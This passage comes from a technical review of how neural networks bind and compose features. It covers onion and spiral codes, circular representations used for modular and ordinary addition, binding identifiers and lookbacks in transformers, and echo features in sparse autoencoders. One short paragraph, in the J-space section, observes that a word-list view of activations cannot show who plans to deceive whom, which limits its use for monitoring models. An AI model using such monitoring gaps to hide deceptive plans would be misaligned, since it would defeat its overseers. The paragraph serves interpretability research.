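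A linear readout can identify the first token but not the second. Any weights that respond to b in second place respond 2.5 times as strongly to b in first place, because b's vector has the same direction in both positions. In tensor product terms, the role vectors have only one dimension, so no unbinding vector can isolate the second position.

Csordás and colleagues found this code in GRUs, recurrent networks whose gates control how much each new input changes the state. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Each token they produced became their next input, so they could subtract it. The smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95 per cent of new sequences without error, and the larger ones repeated 97 to 100 per cent.

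The researchers had expected each position to have its own linear subspace. They tested this with interchange interventions, using a learned rotation of the state to look for a separate set of coordinates for each position. Next they tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Finally they tested the onion code by replacing the token at position j in the state h:

h′ = h + sⱼ ∗ (new − old)

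The vectors "new" and "old" are learned and stay the same at every position. The scale sⱼ has one entry per unit and combines exponential decay with a linear term. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network then output the intended sequence:

| Units | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
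| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled replacement works. It also works in the largest networks, although they use a separate subspace for each position rather than an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the replacement can imitate those subspaces because each unit has its own rate of decay. The behavior of the gates supports this distinction between the small and large networks. In the 64-unit network, the gates closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, while in the 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions.

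Probes on the 64-unit networks supported the same conclusion. A linear probe recovered 1 per cent of whole sequences and a small non-linear network recovered 4 per cent, but a probe that read and removed one token at a time recovered 97 per cent.

The onion code saves space because it needs 30 directions instead of one for each of the 270 pairings of token and position. But lack of space can't fully explain why networks use it. 64-unit networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input still repeated the sequences almost perfectly, and the intervention on pairs succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, a network has no easy way to remove the tokens it has already produced. The onion code suits only tasks that read a sequence in a fixed order, since reaching the fifth token requires removing the first four.

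### Shrinking and turning together

Training on real words may produce a slightly different code. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a 128-unit recurrent network that had learned to repeat 30,000 English words. They measured how each phoneme (speech sound) changed the network's state. The change got smaller at later positions, as in an onion code, but its direction also rotated, so the same phoneme at two distant positions changed the state in nearly perpendicular directions.

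Momeni and colleagues therefore tested a "spiral" code, which shrinks a phoneme's vector and rotates it by an angle proportional to its position. For edits that turned a real word into a non-word, the spiral replacement succeeded 72 per cent of the time, the onion replacement 63 per cent, and swapping separate subspaces at most 17 per cent. Whether rotation helped depended on the formula for the scale. Adding it to a scale that could only decay raised accuracy from 64 to 72 per cent, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy from 65 to 62 per cent. These results come from a single trained network.

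The same researchers also analysed recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in a word, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. The recordings had too few repetitions to test for rotation, and they don't show whether the brain uses the magnitudes to track position.

### Addition as rotation

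With the months on a circle, adding the step from January to February to July gave June instead of August. Rotating July by 30 degrees gives the right answer. In general, to turn the point at angle a through a further angle b, one computes

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For example, what month is five months after August? On the same circle, August is at 210 degrees and five months are 150 degrees:

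- cos(a + b) = (−0.866)(−0.866) − (−0.5)(0.5) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1
- sin(a + b) = (−0.5)(−0.866) + (−0.866)(0.5) = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

The point (1, 0), at 0 degrees, represents January. January also follows December on the circle, because 360 degrees and 0 degrees are the same point. Adding months on the circle is therefore addition modulo 12, which keeps only the remainder after division by 12.

If b is fixed, the two formulas multiply (cos a, sin a) by the role matrix [cos b −sin b / sin b cos b]. If both numbers vary, every term is a product of a reading of a and a reading of b, so the network has to multiply. The result is not additive. Starting from January, let one feature add six months and the other add one. The interaction vector is

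w = August − July − February + January = (0.27, −1.00)

This is about twice as long as the step from January to February.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on modular addition learned to do it by rotation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes their network as a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The network gives each candidate answer c a score based on cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct.

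A single circle makes this score imprecise. With 113 numbers, one step is only 3.2 degrees, so the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network therefore uses several circles, each with a different step size. Suppose one step on a second circle is 40/113 of a full turn. Only the correct answer then scores 1 on both circles. Its neighbours score −0.61 on the second circle, and a number 17 steps away scores 0.99 on the second but only 0.59 on the first.

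Finding a circle doesn't prove that a network rotates points around it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues showed that networks trained on modular addition can learn a different algorithm, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm above. A network can also use several algorithms in parallel.

### Circles in language models

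In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of similar vectors in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles.

Engels and colleagues also defined when such a shape counts as a single feature. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if rotating and shifting it can make its two coordinates statistically independent, or split it into features that never occur together. They give latitude and longitude as a possible example of independent coordinates. On a circle, each coordinate restricts the other, so if the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0. In their tests on the activations, the weekday circle was harder to reduce than typical groups. They concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that the models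 use the circles to answer questions about adding days and months.

Ordinary addition seems to use circles too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described each number by nine quantities: its value, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. So 37 and 47 are at the same point on the period-10 circle but not on the period-100 circle. Together, the circles and the line for the number's value form a generalised helix.

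To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's state with the fitted helix for the right one. In GPT-J, the helix raised the right answer's score by 7.21, and the actual state raised it by 8.34. The nine directions of greatest variance raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variance on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably leaves out some of the model's information about numbers.

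The state at the last token of the problem also fits a helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models use the clock algorithm. But the fit mainly shows how a model represents the answer, which it could compute in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which individual neurons implement a collection of heuristics.

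The most detailed test so far found rotation on different circles from the expected ones. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Instead of moving around the 12-month circle, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Three results support this:

- When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, such swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.
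- Copying in the other direction, from months to addition, made the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. It never output a month.
- The copied state distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a 12-month circle.

The model combines the two numbers in layer 18, but at that token the circle for the resulting month appears only in layers 22 to 25. The addition still uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. The neurons for each period together produce a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle with that period. Disabling all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer's feed-forward part reduced it only to 86 per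 cent.

In the calendar tasks, about 17 of these neurons receive one number through the gate and the other through the second input, so the gated layer computes the kind of products that rotation requires. These findings can be compatible with those of Engels and colleagues if the model first identifies the month from its circle and then converts it to a number.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

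The seven days of the week leave gaps on their circle, and the points in those gaps may not mean anything. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along curves fitted to points like these match differences in the model's output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that moving the state around the weekday circle changed the output smoothly only when they did it late in the network. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and quick change between days.

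Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps between days might represent times of day, because "early" and "late" moved a day's vector towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

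The weekday circle therefore seems to hold seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues point out that this may not apply to other concepts, because days of the week, unlike colour, are discrete.

### Which linear claims fail

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. The three claims most relevant to composition are that a feature has one dimension, that its strength shows only how intensely it is present, and that features combine by addition.

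| Case | Contradicts one-dimensional features? | Contradicts strength as intensity? | Contradicts addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion code | no | yes, strength gives the position | no |
| Circle of days | yes | no | no |
| Adding numbers by rotation | yes | no | yes |

The onion code is a sum of one scaled vector per position, so it is additive across positions. The scaled replacement supports this, since the change it makes depends only on the position and the two tokens exchanged. The code is non-linear in the sense that retrieving a later token takes several non-linear steps.

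The usual reply about circles is that they still lie in a linear subspace, because every point on a circle has the form (cos θ)e₁ + (sin θ)e₂, a weighted sum of two fixed directions. A linear readout can also identify each day. Projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. Engels and colleagues accept this and say they call the circle non-linear only because the subspace has more than one dimension. As Csordás and colleagues note, Olah argued in 2024 that the claim about directions matters more than the claim about one dimension.

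The reply holds for probes and subspace swaps, which work on a plane as well as on a line. It applies less to steering, because most points in the plane are not on the circle. Neither doubling Monday's vector nor adding it to Thursday's gives a day. Engels and colleagues' revised hypothesis allows for this by treating the state as a sum of features that may each have several dimensions. The model can then add a weekday to the other features in a sentence, even though the possible weekday values form a curve.

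Addition by rotation is a stronger exception because the two numbers being combined interact with each other. But as with a bilinear layer, the input can still be additive, and only the output has to contain the interaction.

### Magnitude codes in large models

So far, the evidence for onion codes comes from small recurrent networks. In their survey of counterexamples, Lee and colleagues list the code only for a GRU. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it could also arise in transformers but didn't test this. The code would be less useful in a transformer, which keeps a separate state for each token instead of compressing a sequence into one vector. A transformer also rescales each state before a layer reads it, which removes the state's overall length but preserves the relative lengths of its parts, so it would not prevent peeling.

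Several studies find information in the magnitudes of large models' states. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) describes vectors that distinguish function words, such as "the", from content words, such as nouns, but only when angle and magnitude are considered together. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that the magnitude of the state correlates with the activity of features related to reasoning. It calls magnitude a coarse signal because a state's magnitude can be large for unrelated reasons. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), changes to direction and changes to magnitude impaired different functions, even when both moved the state by the same distance. None of these findings shows that a model stores different items at different magnitudes along the same direction.

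Gupta and colleagues' results on uncertainty come closest to showing a magnitude code for a specific feature. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the two days became equally likely, the state moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre of the circle, but its direction stayed about as close to that of one of the two days. Distance from the centre seems to encode how definite the day is, which fits the usual view that a feature's strength represents its intensity.

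## Binding across tokens by position, identifier and pointer

After a transformer has read "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it has a separate state for each of "Pete", "jam", "Ann" and "pie", so it doesn't have to pack the whole sentence into one vector. To answer "What does Ann love?", however, an attention head has to copy a food to the last token of the question. Two foods are available, so something in the state of "pie" must mark it as Ann's.

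The mark could be a label that "Ann" and "pie" share, their place in the list, or a copy of "Ann" stored at "pie". In the language models discussed here, a token can take in information only from earlier tokens, so the state of "pie" can contain information about Ann, but the state of "Ann" in the list cannot contain information about pie.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds matching vectors to the two members of a pair. In pair number k, the states of a name e and an attribute a are

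name: f(e) + b(k)

attribute: g(a) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) are the binding identifier of pair k. They can differ, as long as a later layer can match them to each other.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B and short texts about where two people live. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the states of "France" at every layer with those of another country from a different text, and kept all the other states fixed. The model's answer for Alice changed to the new country's capital, while its answer for Bob was still Bangkok. The information about Alice's country is therefore concentrated at that one token.

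They then changed the apparent positions of the tokens. These models use position only when they compute attention, so this can be done without changing the tokens' states. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which name it belonged to. If the model had matched names to countries by raw position, the answers would have switched.

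The most direct test used vector arithmetic. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one token and subtracted it from the other, which should exchange their identifiers. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the original text supports:

| Identifiers exchanged on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
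|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99% | 100% |
| the two countries | 0% | 3% |
| the two names | 0% | 1% |
| names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means the model gave the other person's city, since guessing would give 50 per cent. The last row shows that the edits did not just damage the states, because two edits that each reversed the answers cancelled out when applied together. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

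The exchange also affected answers that required further reasoning. One task stated that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, added that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. Exchanging the identifiers on either the names or the countries reduced LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 73–79 per cent to 24–28 per cent.

Identifiers from one task often work in another. With three pairs, where chance is 33 per cent, accuracy on the capitals task was 88 per cent with its own identifiers, 80 per cent with those from a task about food, and 71 per cent with those from a task about coloured shapes. Sums and differences of identifiers also worked if the resulting vectors were far enough apart. The interventions succeeded more often in larger models.

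Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned model. They gave it a multiple-choice task that listed the options "Negative" and "Positive" with a letter for each. When they copied in the states of just the last part of an option word and the space after it from a text with the letters swapped, the answer almost always changed. Those tokens are the same in both texts and would have the same identifiers, so their states must contain the letter itself.

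### Additive states and multiplicative matching

Within each token, the identifier is simply added to the word's vector. A table of words against identifiers therefore has an interaction vector of zero. As with the coloured shapes, adding up such states would lose the binding:

(Pete + b(1)) + (jam + c(1)) + (Ann + b(2)) + (pie + c(2))

The sum of the four states stays the same if "jam" and "pie" change places, so the identifiers work only because the states remain at separate tokens, where an attention head can compare them one at a time.

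The comparison cannot be additive. Suppose the identifiers of the two pairs are +1 and −1 along some direction. Two identifiers match if both are +1 or both are −1. As with exclusive-or, a linear readout cannot detect a match. Attention scores can detect one because they are sums of products, and the product of two identifiers is +1 only when they match.

Suppose the question about Ann provides the value −1, and the attention head multiplies it by 3 and by the value at each food, which is +1 for "jam" and −1 for "pie". The scores are then −3 for "jam" and +3 for "pie". Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, so "pie" receives e³/(e³ + e⁻³), or 99.8 per cent, of the weight. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some attention heads compare identifiers in this way.

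### Order as an identifier

In a simple list, a pair's identifier could just be its position, such as "second". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for this in texts about seven boxes and their contents. They collected the states of the box labels and found the directions along which these states varied most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction tracked the boxes' order of appearance. Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models had similar directions.

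Moving the state along this direction changed the answer. In one text, Box Z contained coffee, and the next six boxes contained a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. When Dai and colleagues moved the state of "Z" by one to six steps, the model gave the contents of the matching box each time except at the third step, where it answered map instead of coat. They explain such errors by the range of values that each place in the order covers, which means a fixed step can stay within one range or skip the next.

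When a text gives several facts about each person, one number is not enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that name each person's city of birth and current city. They fitted a regression to the states of the cities in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found two directions, one for the order of the people and one for the order of the relations. The cities form a grid on these two axes, with one cell for each pairing of person and relation.

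A regular grid is additive, because moving to the next person changes the state by the same step for every relation. A linear regression on two order numbers favours such a layout, so the interventions are better evidence than the grid. When the researchers moved a city's state across the grid, the model's score for that city was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly with distance. Disturbing the state along the grid's two directions sharply reduced accuracy, but disturbing it in a random subspace had little or no effect.

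### Lookbacks

An order label at "pie" is useful only if the question leads to the same label. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how this happens in stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink. They call the mechanism a lookback:

1. The model copies a piece of information, such as "second character", to two later tokens.
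2. One copy, the address, sits beside the information to be retrieved, which they call the payload.
3. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the token where the model will need the payload.
4. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and copies the payload.

Answering a question about a character's drink takes two lookbacks. In the first, the final token has pointers to the character and the container. These match the addresses at one of the drinks, and the payload is that drink's place in the order, such as "second drink". In the second, this label is the pointer, and the payload is the word "coffee".

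Prakash and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with interchange interventions. In the original story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In the source story, the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Replacing the final token's state in layers 34 to 52 with the one from the source story changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The swap must have transferred a pointer to the first drink, which the model followed in the original story. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea", because the state now contained the retrieved word.

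Another experiment exchanged the order labels at the characters and containers. This changed the answer only if the researchers kept the states of the drinks fixed. Otherwise the exchange altered both the pointers and the addresses, so they still matched. Similarly, exchanging both sets of identifiers had no effect in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment. The method requires a precise hypothesis about what the model copies and where. Because the experiment used only two characters, it cannot show how well order labels work in longer lists.

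### Three ways to retrieve the same word

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to twenty groups and found that order alone does not explain the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- The **positional** mechanism retrieves a word from the group at a given place in the list. For "What does Ann love?", it finds the second group and returns its food.
- The **lexical** mechanism uses the word in the question. The state of "pie" contains a copy of "Ann", so the model can look for the food marked "Ann".
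- The **reflexive** mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. For "Who loves pie?", "Ann" comes before "pie" in the list, so the state of "Ann" cannot contain a copy of "pie". But "pie" can store a pointer to "Ann". The word "pie" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Ann".

In ordinary text, all three lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which they lead to different words:

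- original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- source: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the state of the last token from the source to the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The result depends on what that state contains:

| Information in the copied state | Answer in the original text |
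|---|---|
| the position "second group" | jam |
| the word "Ann" | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The experiments tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of the smaller models on all ten tasks. With twenty groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the predicted position, so the position signal was still present but imprecise. It became less reliable in the middle as the list got longer, which explains why studies with two or three pairs had found order sufficient.

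The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, compensate for this. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer was the last word in a group, and the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. This is expected if information can only move forward through the text.

Copying a pointer to "pie" and copying the answer "pie" would produce the same output, so the reflexive result needed a further check. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at the same layer, but it did when they copied the state one layer later. The earlier state therefore contained a pointer, which failed because "cod" was not in the original text, and the later state contained the answer itself.

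Blocking attention gave more evidence that the two mechanisms move information along different paths. When the question asked for the first word in a group, blocking attention from the question's word to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the lexical mechanism could supply the answer, accuracy stayed at 90 per cent even with attention blocked from the question's word to all the listed words.

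### Adding up the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms into one formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = P(i) + L(i) + R(i)

P is a bell curve centred on the group the positional mechanism selects, and its width depends on the position. L is non-zero only for the group the lexical mechanism selects, and R only for the group the reflexive mechanism selects. The heights and widths are learned from interventions, and the scores are then turned into probabilities.

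On a task about musicians, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2B's actual probabilities, which the paper's abstract reports as 95 per cent agreement. The score measures how closely two probability distributions overlap, with 1 for identical distributions, not how often the formula predicts the right word. The researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so the score is weak evidence of how well the formula works on individual texts.

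A formula that put all its probability on the positional group scored 0.44, slightly worse than one that gave every group the same probability. A formula that kept all three mechanisms but replaced the bell curve with a single position scored about 0.85, so the blurring of position is an important part of the explanation.

Matching requires multiplication, but the scores from the three matches roughly add together. The lexical signal, however, became stronger when its group was close to the positional signal's group, and weaker when it was close to the reflexive signal's group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with either of the others, the model consistently gave the right answer.

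They also inserted unrelated sentences between the groups. As the added text approached 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the position signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except in the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Objects in images

Vision-language models also have to bind features, for example to report the colour of the square on the left. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the information a representation contains about which of all possible objects are present. If a scene contains either a red circle and a blue square or a red square and a blue circle, with equal probability, a plain sum of the features lacks exactly one bit of this information. The paper describes vision models as markedly worse than the brain at binding, especially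 when objects are crowded or share features.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied five models that combine a vision encoder with a language model. The models saw images of three objects in a row or column and were asked about an object's colour, shape or name. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the last token's state with one from a run on another image and question had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20 to 22, the replacement made the model give the colour of the object in the original image at the place encoded in the copied state. From layer 23, the model gave the colour from the other image. As in text, the model first determines a place in the order and then retrieves what is there.

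Most of the order information comes from the vision encoder, and the language model adds to it when the encoder's signal is weak or missing. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an object's place in the order from the parts of the image that contained objects. The probes also gave consistent answers for the background, in strips aligned with each object. A patch of background above the middle object shares its horizontal location, so the probes may be detecting location in the image instead of a label attached to an object. The signal still affects the models' answers, since strengthening it across the whole image corrected up to 55 per cent of their earlier errors on photographs of complex scenes.

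Training on images may also change which mechanism a model learns. In *Seeing to Generalize*, a 2026 paper, models trained only on text used position to bind attributes to objects, while models also trained on images copied the attribute to the object's token, so the state at a shape's token contained its colour. For larger Qwen models, the only evidence is that probes could read colour more easily at the object's token in the vision-language versions, which does not show that those models use it there.

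### Relations read from pairs of tokens

Earlier work looked for relations by comparing the states of two tokens. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning fitted a matrix B so that the squared distance between two transformed word vectors matched the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ steps from word i to word j

In "Pete loves jam", both nouns are one step from the verb and two steps from each other. Placing "loves" at (0, 0), "Pete" at (1, 0) and "jam" at (0, 1) gives these squared distances. Distance has no direction, so "jam loves Pete" has the same distances between the same words. The probe can therefore recover which words are connected, but not who loves whom.

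*H-Probes* (2026) applies a distance probe to recent reasoning and chat models with up to 14 billion parameters. The probe projects the model's state to five dimensions. It was more accurate when it started from more of the state's main directions of variation, up to 50, but removing those directions was then less targeted, so a more accurate probe was not a better guide to what the model uses.

Linear relation maps have a direction, from a subject to a related object. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues approximated this step with a matrix and a constant vector, object ≈ W·subject + b, using a separate W and b for each relation. The approximation worked for some relations but not others. W resembles a role matrix, but the map describes how a model retrieves facts learned in training, such as the instrument a musician plays. As Feng and Steinhardt point out, the link between Ann and pie exists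 only in the current text, so the model has to store it in its activations.

### Roles in a word-indexed subspace

A model may record who did what to whom in a form that a given interpretability tool doesn't show. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a small part of the residual stream that is readable as a list of words. Their method assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, raises the model's score for that word. The active directions form what they call J-space. It accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the activations, but swapping concepts there strongly affects the output.

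A list of words does not show how they belong together. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" would give the same list. This matters for anyone who wants to use J-space to monitor a model. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether J-space also contains roles, such as who deceives whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT.

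They used families of four sentences that vary role and word order separately:

| | Doctor mentioned first | Doctor mentioned second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor acts | The doctor treated the lawyer. | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. |
| Doctor is acted on | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | The lawyer treated the doctor. |

The main experiments had 600 such families, built from three pairs of people and four grammatical constructions. Linear probes tried to read the role from the state at the end of the sentence. For comparison, Dawlah and colleagues also trained probes on what remained after removing the J-space part, and on a random subspace with as many dimensions as the J-space part. Chance is 50 per cent:

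| Probe reads from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| full state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| state without the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The full state therefore contains the role, but linear probes can read almost none of that information from J-space. Non-linear probes gave the same ranking.

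When the probes had to classify a pair of people absent from their training data, accuracy on the full state fell to about 28 per cent, so the high scores do not mean that the state has one general direction for "agent". Role matrices could explain why the probes don't transfer, because with such matrices the effect of exchanging two roles depends on which people fill them. They would not explain why the probes do worse than chance. At the person's own token, probes on the full state transferred to new pairs with 59 to 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 to 52 per cent for J-space.

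Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering. In the two Gemma models, pushing the state along a fitted role direction changed the model's answer about which person was the agent. But it changed the difference between sentences with opposite roles no more than a push along the direction for someone not in the sentence did. This negative result is weak because a separate check on the strength of their edits failed in all three models. To pass, swapping one word's J-space component for another's had to change the output probability by at least 0.05, but the largest change was 0.0048.

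Removing J-space directions reduced accuracy on questions about roles much more in Gemma-3-27B-IT than in Qwen. The researchers removed the ten most active directions at the person's token and compared the effect on these questions with the effect on questions about which person matched a professional description. In Gemma, accuracy on roles fell from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on the other questions remained at 92 per cent. Removing a random subspace caused almost no extra loss of accuracy on roles. In Qwen, accuracy on roles fell only from 79.0 to 76.8 per cent.

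Gemma-3-12B is harder to classify. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 per cent, and the relative damage to roles was almost as large as in the 27-billion-parameter model. But accuracy on the comparison questions also fell, and the two kinds of question already differed in difficulty. Dawlah and colleagues count this as no binding-specific damage, but it would be fairer to call the result inconclusive. Removing J-space directions at the end of the sentence, where the probes had easily decoded the role from the full state, had almost no effect in any model.

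The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT is compatible with the probe results, because a model may need J-space to identify the person before it can assign a role, even if it stores the role elsewhere. It is unclear why only this model shows a clear effect, since it is the only instruction-tuned model of the three and is also larger than the other Gemma. Dawlah and colleagues propose repeating the ablation on the base version of Gemma-3-27B to separate the effects of size and tuning.

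## What composition does to feature dictionaries and steering

To change a network's behaviour, researchers often use a vector from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or from a probe. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas described how these tools might fail if the network binds features together. The dictionary might contain the same concept several times. It might also miss other features entirely, a possibility they call "dark matter". They describe their arguments as conjectural, and later work has tested parts of them.

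### Echo features

Take m concepts with random vectors v₁, …, vₘ of length one. Let x and y be sums of these vectors in which each concept appears independently with probability 1/m, so each sum contains one concept on average. Suppose the network stores the ordered pair (x, y) with a role matrix for the second item, using a random orthogonal matrix A:

z = x + Ay = Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Avᵢ)

The vectors Avᵢ are nearly perpendicular to the original ones, so z is a sparse sum of 2m separate vectors with independent strengths. A good dictionary learner should recover all of them, which means 2,000 vectors when m = 1,000. Nothing in the data indicates that v₇ and Av₇ are the same concept in different places. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items would give 3,000 vectors, and a tree with 32 leaves would give 32,000.

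The prediction assumes that the learner succeeds. If A is random, it turns random vectors into other random vectors, so any synthetic sum of sparse random vectors can test this assumption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 such vectors in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of the right size. Three types of autoencoder explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true vectors. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right vectors.

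Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, looked for the cause of such failures. They trained autoencoders on sparse sums that left out certain combinations of features, then tested them on those combinations. A classical algorithm that solves for the feature strengths separately for each input was about 97 per cent accurate on the downstream task when given the true vectors, even with 10,000 features. With the autoencoder's vectors, it did little better than the autoencoder, so the main problem was the autoencoder's dictionary. Classical dictionary learning worked well with up to 500 features, but with 5,000 its vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. The example with 2,000 vectors may be easier than these tests because only two vectors are active on average.

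Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for echo features in a real network by using a single linear map to pair up many duplicated entries. As with the digits in different positions, a matrix that fits only a few pairs is weak evidence. In a 500-dimensional layer with 1,000 duplicated concepts, 500 pairs could determine the matrix and the other 500 could test it.

Zhang and McCoy came close to this test with their simple sentences about occupations. They built autoencoders directly from the fitted tensor products instead of training them, with one dictionary entry for each word in each role. Each of the 77 occupations could be subject or object, so "actor" had two entries, and the five verbs brought the total to 159. These autoencoders explained 96 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 98 per cent for ordinary trained ones.

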